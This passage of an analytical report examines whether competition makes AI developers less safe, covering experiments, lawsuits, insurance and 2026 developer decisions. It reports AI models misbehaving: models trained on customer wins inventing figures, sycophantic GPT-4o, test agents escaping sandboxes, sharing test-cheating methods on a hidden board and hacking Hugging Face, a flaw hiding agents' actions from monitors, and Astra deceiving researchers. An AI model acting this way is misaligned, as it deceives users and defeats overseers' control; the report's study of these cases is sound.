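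The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled. This resembles the fear of missing out in Choi and colleagues' model. But the link was weaker in an analysis that accounted for some pairs being more reckless overall, and Fernández Domingos and Han had not included it in their preregistered predictions.

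The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of past behaviour, because a player can get ahead in this game only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival.

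The experiment also cannot show that the race itself made people reckless, because every participant had a rival. Someone playing alone might still have chosen Unsafe, which paid more in every round. Testing this would have required some participants to play for the same money without an opponent.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more, much as Alchian's managers copy profitable firms. The chance that a player switches to a strategy that earns *D* more is

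1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β* × *D*))

where *β* measures how strongly earnings guide the copying. With strong copying, constant Unsafe play wins at the 10 percent maximum. At 90 percent, the winning strategy is to start with Safe and then repeat the rival's last choice. But the *β* that best fits the participants' behaviour is only 0.01. At that value, a player would copy a strategy that earned 50 more only 62 percent of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

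### Language models trained to win customers

A company that uses a language model to write its advertisements can train it on the ones that sell. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this affects the model's honesty. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling electronics, writing speeches for election candidates, and turning news articles into social media posts. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts.

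El and Zou had a model write two sales pitches for each product. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then played 20 customers with different personalities, who each chose one pitch. El and Zou trained the first model to write more like the winning pitch. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the customers would say about both pitches. They compared each model's pitches before and after training, on products it hadn't seen, and used GPT-4o to check them for harmful content.

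The table shows some results for text feedback. The second column shows how far a model's win rate against the version from before training is above 50 percent, the rate expected if training had not improved the model.

| Model and task | Extra wins, in percentage points | Type of harmful output | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
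| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most kinds of harmful output became more common, but some of the percentage increases reflect small absolute changes. El and Zou describe the first row as a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, which amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The change in Qwen's social media posts was much larger, with invented figures becoming nearly three times as common. For the election task, the summary of results pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation, so the two figures do not show a trade-off within one model.

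El and Zou also used the word "disinformation" broadly, applying it to any number that was not in the source. In one post, the trained model reported a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of 78. In a sales pitch, it described a watch case as made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Both claims are false or unsupported, but neither resembles an organised campaign to mislead voters.

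The simulated customers could not independently check such claims, so a made-up detail could make a product more attractive without ever leading to disappointment. Real buyers eventually handle the watch case, and some return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise made-up details in this way. The experiment therefore resembles a market in which buyers never discover a product's quality, and Klein and Leffler would also expect cheating in such a market.

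The personalities were also odd, since they included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced them with short profiles giving age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, the trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language increased by nearly a fifth on average. But invented figures in election speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour in social media posts fell slightly.

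El and Zou also showed pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 56 percent of 925 choices. This is good evidence that the sales skills carried over to real people, though only 38 people took part, judging 49 products. It is not evidence that they preferred deception, because a trained pitch may have been more persuasive and, separately, more likely to contain an error.

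As in the race experiment, competition was always present. El and Zou did not train any model on pitches chosen at random, or on customers' ratings of one pitch at a time. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the dishonesty came from competing, from pleasing an audience or from further training of any kind. Developers also train deployed models to win users' approval, which could encourage the same dishonesty even in the models of a company with no competitors.

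### From participants to companies

The sums at stake in these experiments were tiny, and a prize of £2 is a poor guide to how a company behaves when it could win or lose billions. Larger sums might tempt people more, but decisions about them also involve lawyers, safety staff and directors who can object. The students and online volunteers had nobody to overrule them and didn't have to face their victims or customers afterwards.

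The experiments also differ in who bears the harm. In the race game, reckless players could lose only their own money, so they bore all of the harm they risked (an internalised share of 100 percent). Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time, which suggests that making developers pay for accidents may not be enough to stop a race if going first is valuable. In the experiments with the mouse and the leprosy patient, the harm fell on outsiders who could not claim compensation. None of these experiments combined a race with harm to outsiders, although developers of dangerous AI systems may be racing and putting outsiders at risk at the same time.

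Perhaps the largest gap in these experiments is that nobody went out of business. Competition can spread a harmful practice without changing anyone's values if careful firms close or careless ones grow. Suppose half of all sellers refuse to sell a harmful product. In Falk and Szech's market, where each person could trade only once, their refusal could prevent up to half of the harm. But it might prevent none if the other sellers could expand to serve every customer. So competition could do a great deal of harm even though Huber and colleagues found a small average effect.

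The language models are closer to real products than the volunteers are to real executives, because companies can use the same training methods. The experiments with models also show how a firm could end up with a dishonest product without anyone choosing dishonesty. A manager who saw only the sales figures would keep the new model, and the firm would notice the invented details only if it tested for them before release.

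## Whether customers, investors and insurers penalise unsafe AI

The models that El and Zou trained could win customers with made-up details because the simulated customers never found out. Real customers sometimes find out, and investors, courts and insurers can also penalise a careless developer. If markets punish unsafe deployment, the developers involved in the incidents of 2025 and 2026 should have lost sales, fallen in value, paid damages or faced higher premiums. In the first example, these penalties had to cover 40 percent of the expected harm before care cost less than carelessness.

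### A fault that users noticed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had revealed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This was a fast recall for a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

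But the wish to please users had also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this and other changes weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the small group of users who tried it had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

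Users therefore rewarded the flattery in a short trial, and the problem became obvious only after a few days of wide use. Some harms take much longer to appear. A person who slowly comes to depend on a flattering chatbot may be one of its most satisfied customers and is unlikely to complain.

Neither of OpenAI's statements gives a figure for customers lost over the episode, but OpenAI did change its rules in response. Until then, the tests that could stop a launch had mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI promised that problems such as deception and unreliability could now stop a launch too, even if users liked the model. A rival that made no such promise could still release a model with these problems if users preferred it.

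OpenAI withdrew the update within days but kept GPT-4o itself in the consumer app until 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Many of the lawsuits described below concern GPT-4o's general behaviour, not only those few days in April.

### A fault that users wanted

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Around the start of 2026, users prompted it to make thousands of sexualised images of real people without their consent. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Faces Second UK Probe for Grok Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that the victims were largely women and included children.

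The users who asked for these images got what they wanted, so they had no reason to leave. X at first put the responsibility on them, warning on 4 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Mediaweek, *UK launches investigation into Elon Musk's Grok AI*). Musk had restricted Grok's image tools by 9 January, according to Fortune.

Three days later the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X. Claims Journal's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that X could face fines or restrictions on its service, and that the British, French and Indian governments had condemned Grok. If X did not comply, Ofcom could ask a court to make internet providers block the site. In February the UK's data protection regulator began investigating whether xAI had mishandled personal data. The UK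 also made it a crime to create such images with AI, and the government planned to ban companies from supplying tools designed to make them.

Musk restricted the tools before the formal investigation began, so bad publicity or the threat of regulation may have been enough to change Grok. But most of the pressure came from people who were neither buying nor selling it. Users repeatedly "undressed" Daisy Dixon with Grok, and she told the BBC that she felt humiliated. Leaving X in protest would not have stopped anyone from making more pictures of her.

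The episode did not put Grok's developer out of business. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Because Musk runs both companies, the merger is weak evidence of how outside investors judged the episode. It may also allow revenue from rockets and satellites to fund Grok, in which case a loss of users would take longer to force a change.

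### What business buyers would pay for

Businesses should be better than individuals at punishing an unsafe developer, since many can test a product and negotiate a contract. But their decisions are hard to interpret. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that the leading developers have to stop customers from moving to models with published weights, which can be cheaper to run and are considered safer by some people. A business that wants more safety may therefore make the same switch as one that wants a lower bill, so counting lost customers would not show how much they valued safety.

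Asking business customers whether they would penalise unsafe AI would not settle the question, because a manager can say that safety matters without paying anything for it. A developer could learn more by offering some customers an extra safeguard at a higher price. Suppose it makes a profit of $4,000 a year on each business customer. The safeguard costs $300 a year per customer to run, and the developer raises its annual price by $500. It then makes $4,200 on each customer who stays, so its total profit rises if fewer than about one in 20 leave.

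The developer would need to test safeguards for outsiders separately, since customers have less reason to pay for those.

### Why a rising valuation proves little

OpenAI's valuation kept rising through the incidents of 2026. Reuters reported in September that the company was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Between those months, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports the same target valuation and says the company is preparing to go public. According to Mills, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars.

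These are asking prices, which investors may refuse to pay. Even if they pay, a 64 percent rise doesn't show that the incidents cost nothing. If OpenAI would otherwise have been worth $1.5 trillion, the incidents cost its owners $100 billion. An incident may also impress some investors, because breaking into another company's computers shows that an agent is capable.

Comparing OpenAI with another developer would not fully solve the problem. If an accident at one company makes investors expect stricter laws for all developers, its rivals lose value too, and the comparison understates the loss from the accident. But if customers move to a rival, the rival's gain makes the comparison overstate the loss.

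Economists usually handle this with an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of the news with the return they would have expected from the rest of the market. The estimated effect is

*R* − (*a* + *b* × *M*)

Here *R* is the share's return that day and *M* is the market's. The numbers *a* and *b*, which come from earlier data, describe how the share normally moves with the market. If *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2, the share would normally rise by 1.2 percent on a day when the market rises by 1 percent. If it falls by 3 percent instead, the estimated effect is a fall of 4.2 percent. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, that is a loss of about $59 billion.

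The method needs a daily share price, which OpenAI and Anthropic will not have until they go public. Even then, it will miss most incidents. If the share price typically moves by 2 percent a day independently of the wider market, an incident has to cost shareholders roughly $56 billion before its effect clearly stands out from those movements. A $1 billion lawsuit would go undetected, although it might be more than enough to justify better testing.

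Investors also have reasons to accept more danger than the public would. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend over $7 trillion on expanding AI in the next five years, and argues that developers can earn this back only by outpacing their competitors. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If a company worth $1.4 trillion releases a system with a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $14 billion. Their internalised share therefore cannot exceed 14 percent, however well they understand the danger.

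### The chatbot lawsuits

Courts can make a developer pay for harm that its customers and investors ignore. In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his own life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company took care. OpenAI denies the allegations and, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, argues that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm.

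MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave them information about harming themselves. Coordination should make it cheaper for each family to investigate how OpenAI designed GPT-4o, since the families can share much of the work.

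More claims followed in October. A law firm and its partners filed three, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two from people who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

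Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which lets users talk to chatbots that play real or fictional characters, in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case. ABC 17 News found four more settlements with the families of teenagers in New York, Colorado and Texas. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the court filings contain no admission of liability and that the companies did not disclose the terms.

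The lawsuits seem to have changed the product before any court decided whether the companies were liable. In October 2025, as claims mounted and a federal inquiry was under way, Character.AI announced it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats. The company said this went further than its competitors had. The ban gave up part of the market, so the company presumably expected to lose more by keeping those users.

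The families' lawyers say that Character.AI's two founders built a chatbot at Google and left in 2021 after Google refused to release it. In 2024, Google rehired them and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. If the lawyers are right, Google's caution did not keep the technology off the market, and Google later paid a high price for some of it. Nobody outside the case can compare the settlements with that price without knowing what the families received.

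Two of the suits against OpenAI allege that it guarded against copyright infringement more strictly than against harm to users. The Raines allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o gave their daughter a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication, though OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a firmer limit than medical advice. OpenAI had not yet answered their claim in court, but said she had used a model it has since discontinued. If the contrast is accurate, one possible reason is that publishers can prove copying and afford long lawsuits, whereas most people who get bad medical advice never sue.

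The share of harm that a developer pays for through the courts is roughly

(fraction of victims who claim) × (fraction of claims that succeed) × (payment as a fraction of the loss)

If one victim in ten claims, half of the claims succeed and each successful claimant recovers 80 percent of their loss, the firm responsible bears 4 percent of the total loss. For it to bear 40 percent with the same number of successful claims, each successful claimant would have to receive eight times their loss. Large damages, legal fees and publicity that drives customers away could make up part of the difference.

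The total also matters less to a very large company. A thousand settlements of $10 million each would cost $10 billion. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion and a valuation of $1.4 trillion, that is a quarter of a year's revenue but only 0.7 percent of the valuation. Investors who expect the company to grow quickly may consider that an acceptable cost.

Victims who never used the product face further obstacles. In 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and lawsuits allege that ChatGPT enabled the attack. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of these lawsuits. The company argues that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product. The first argument would mainly affect non-users, but the second could also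 weaken product liability claims by users' families if other courts accepted it.

Recent cases against social media companies suggest that AI developers cannot be sure of winning lawsuits over harm. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California found such companies liable for harm to children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those companies could also invoke a 1996 US law that largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. That law may protect AI developers less, because a chatbot helps to write the harmful text.

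### Insurers that won't insure

Insurance can make developers pay for a rare danger before it causes harm, but only if insurers are willing to cover it and can tell careful developers from careless ones.

Many insurers are looking for ways to avoid covering harm from AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and a category that includes libel. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that more insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but that nobody will know how widely insurers are using them until businesses renew their policies.

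Some insurers have written broader exclusions. Berkley's excludes any claim arising from anyone's actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, as National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains. Such broad wording may fail to protect the insurer, because courts read an ambiguous exclusion in the customer's favour. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes AI exclusions and says it will advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

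The broker Aon estimates that over 90 percent of insured AI risk is currently "silent", meaning the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* describes this as a growing worry for insurers. Silent cover does little to encourage care. Suppose an AI tool invents a line in a patient's notes, the doctor misses it and the patient dies of the wrong treatment. The doctor's insurer will probably pay, but the developer may pay nothing, and the doctor's premium may have been the same whichever tool she used.

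An insurance exclusion doesn't reward care either, because it applies equally to the safest AI tool and the most dangerous one. It mainly returns the risk to the business that uses the tool. That could help indirectly, since an uninsured business has more reason to choose a reliable tool or to demand that the developer cover its losses.

A few insurers sell cover for AI, including Munich Re, which offers a policy for errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million. Insurers often base such policies on simulated tests of how often a model goes wrong, so applying for one is a kind of safety audit. But a $50 million limit is too low to change a large developer's decisions by itself. If better testing cut the yearly chance of a maximum claim from 2 percent to 1 percent, a fair premium would fall by only $500,000, which is unlikely to make a developer delay an important launch.

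Insurers that specialise in AI estimate the leading developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. They have an interest in making the danger sound large, but they also admit that they can't cover it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs one of them, Testudo, said the developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Some people in the industry want the US government to guarantee these liabilities, which would leave taxpayers paying for part of the harm.

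When an AI agent attacks another company, the victim's insurance is more likely to pay than the developer's. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access to the victim's systems, whether a person or a program was responsible. A developer's policy may require proof of a "system failure" or a wrongful act by the company. The loss therefore falls first on the victim's insurer, and how much the developer bears depends on whether that insurer can recover the money from the developer.

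Insurance might influence executives more than companies. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover directors' personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem internally. An executive might ignore a $500,000 saving for the company but pay close attention to the risk of losing her own house. That risk could also discourage companies from recording safety problems.

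### Which harms developers pay for

The table gives rough judgements based on these cases and on the agents that deleted customers' databases. None of them is a measurement.

| Harm | Who can make the developer pay | Likely internalised share |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot becomes irritating or obviously unreliable | Users, by leaving | High |
| A coding agent deletes a customer's files | Business customers | High if it happens often, lower if it is rare |
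| An agent breaks into another company's systems | The victim or its insurer | Moderate if they can trace the attack and prove fault |
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or encourages self-harm | Users and their families, in court | Low, but probably rising |
| Users make sexual images of people who did not consent | Regulators, and victims who can afford to sue | Low |
| A criminal plans an attack with a chatbot's help | Victims, if courts accept their claims | Very low so far |
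| A catastrophe does more damage than the developer is worth | Courts, up to the value of its assets | Very low for the largest disasters |

Customers mostly punish the faults in the first two rows. The developer pays for the next four only if someone else forces it to, often years later. Data on settlements would improve these estimates most, particularly if they showed how many victims never claimed. A few published totals for each type of harm would be enough, and they need not identify any family.

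For harm to customers, the most useful figures would be cancellations before and after an incident, at the developer involved and its closest rivals. Insurers could also publish the premiums they quote to different developers for the same cover. If a developer with better test results paid no less, insurers would not be rewarding care. These records can't settle the last row, because no developer has yet caused a catastrophe on that scale.

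## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

Courts and customers can penalize a developer after an accident, but the developer has already decided how long to test and when to release, often while rivals were preparing their own launches. Two developers have written that their safety rules depend partly on what rivals do. These statements show what the companies want to be free to do. It is harder to show that rivalry changed a particular decision, because nobody can observe what a developer would have done without rivals.

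### Two policies that mention rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it sets itself for models that could do severe harm. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to check first that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to make sure that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update singled out the clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements.

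It is easy to be more protective than a careless rival. If the rival's filter blocks 60 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocks 95 percent, OpenAI could weaken its filter to 65 percent and still be the more protective of the two. The promise about overall risk therefore matters more, but it still allows the replacement excuse, because a weaker filter at OpenAI may add little harm if criminals can already get the same help from the rival. The excuse is weaker for accidents than for misuse.

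The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected rivalry to affect its safeguards one day, but not that rivalry has done so. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 statements about its model Astra, which are described below.

Since 2023, Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME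 that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Yet Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge partly because of what it expected rivals to do. Anthropic (2026) also explained that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the US government had become less interested in safety rules, and that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A monopolist would have the same trouble with thresholds and hackers, so competition explains only part of the change.

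The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They add that the pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could have triggered a pause. Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place.

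According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic changed the safeguards it promises by default. It used to promise strong ones and keep the option of lowering them if rivals were careless. Now it promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or if it is clearly ahead. Under an appendix that Anthropic kept in its July revision, it will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a good case that catastrophic risk is contained. The appendix doesn't require a delay if a close rival is careless, although a race is most dangerous in that situation.

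Conditional promises could still help. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms that fear missing out will both wait if each trusts the other to wait. But each has to know what the other is doing, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether its conditions hold.

Other developers may follow Anthropic in weakening their frameworks. Eleven companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will weaken theirs without publishing the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced when it weakened its own.

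### Shorter tests

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition and automation are both plausible causes. OpenAI wrote in the same month that it was improving its models more often and had built automated tests to keep up. Such tests might take much less time than human checks and be just as thorough.

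OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o ten days after publishing the revised framework, but it attributed the sycophancy to its reliance on users' ratings, not to a rival's launch date.

Anthropic has also had to make safety decisions under pressure. According to a magazine profile carried by Readwise, a safety question came up when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was closing an investment round that valued the company at over $60 billion. This timing doesn't show that the pressure affected the decision.

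The dates on which developers began and finished testing each model would be better evidence. If tests were regularly shorter when a rival was about to launch, and returned to their usual length afterwards, automation could not explain the pattern.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing more than 1,200 AI agents on systems that were supposed to have no internet connection. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that the agents found a way out and set up a hidden message board, where they shared ways of cheating on the tests. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

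The table lists the main things that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or put off over the next five months.

| When in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped or put off | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| July–August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of such training | Until 28 August | The attack, and tests of Astra |
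| From 7 August | OpenAI | Work on Astra without new security controls | Varied by project | Its own tests of Astra |
| August | Anthropic | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Apparently, break-ins by its own agents |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | At most 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with a successor on 17 November | Its own tests |
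| November | Anthropic | The main training run of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Its own decision, with no accident |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the two weeks to test its research systems for weaknesses and to monitor more of its models' activity. It also says the new security work had caused "great cost and delays". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest run restarted.

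The slowdown on Astra had a separate cause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI was following the same framework that lets it lower its requirements if a rival is careless. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

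According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic at first took the Hugging Face attack as proof that its own approach was safer. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its test agents had also attacked outside companies. The company and its testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet.

After the September incident, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, without internet access, but OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.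 OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

Permanent precautions may put a developer at a greater disadvantage than these pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, so on a fixed budget it can run them only about 83 percent as much as before. A rival that doesn't monitor keeps this advantage every month, whereas a two-week pause delays a developer only once.

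### A cancelled release

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its task, on authorisation and on communicating with the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*.

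The decision was costly, and OpenAI made it because of its own tests, not an accident involving a customer. But customers would have disliked these faults too. A company that pays for an agent to do its accounts doesn't want it to open other programs without permission and then misreport what it did. So OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back even if it cared nothing about outsiders. Shelving a model that users loved and that endangered only outsiders would have been much clearer evidence of concern for them.

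The delay was also short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the cancelled release would have. OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful one on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. During the delay, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra sales a better model would have brought.

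### A delay without an accident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, and he said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers who had been improving the models' abilities had moved to safety, monitoring and compliance, and Anthropic was moving over 100 more employees. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for part of the lost time.

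Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. Williams and Freund had thought the company unlikely to pause even with the pledge. A developer's written policy is apparently a poor guide to how it will behave, and the developer may be either more or less cautious than the policy suggests.

Money may have made the delay easier. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by going public on 19 November, so it was much less likely to run out of cash than the small airlines in Rose's study. The timing also meant that new investors learned of the delay only after they had bought their shares.

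### What insiders say about the pressure

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked for the option of slowing down, not an immediate slowdown.

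An employee risks little by signing such a letter, particularly when the chief scientist has signed it too, but gives up more by resigning. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that the company and its competitors were building self-improving systems that could destroy humanity.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later, on 12 September. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that he wanted developers to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and governments to help the leading companies agree on limits. Anthropic would give evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and promised to do the same. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that OpenAI didn't need to wait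 for a new law or an antitrust exemption.

Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed a slower pace. The four biggest developers all did so within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

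Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's latest mathematical result came from work on a famous unsolved problem, which its researchers tackled after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. In Choi and colleagues' model, a rumour can start a race, though this race was over research rather than a product release.

### Who gains from a slower race

Some people suspect that the leaders' appeals benefit their own companies. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that large developers can afford the fixed costs of audits but small ones can't. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, complained that a few powerful companies in one country would set the standards and the speed limit, and that they wanted a waiver from antitrust law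 to do it. Others regard Amodei's past warnings as marketing stunts.

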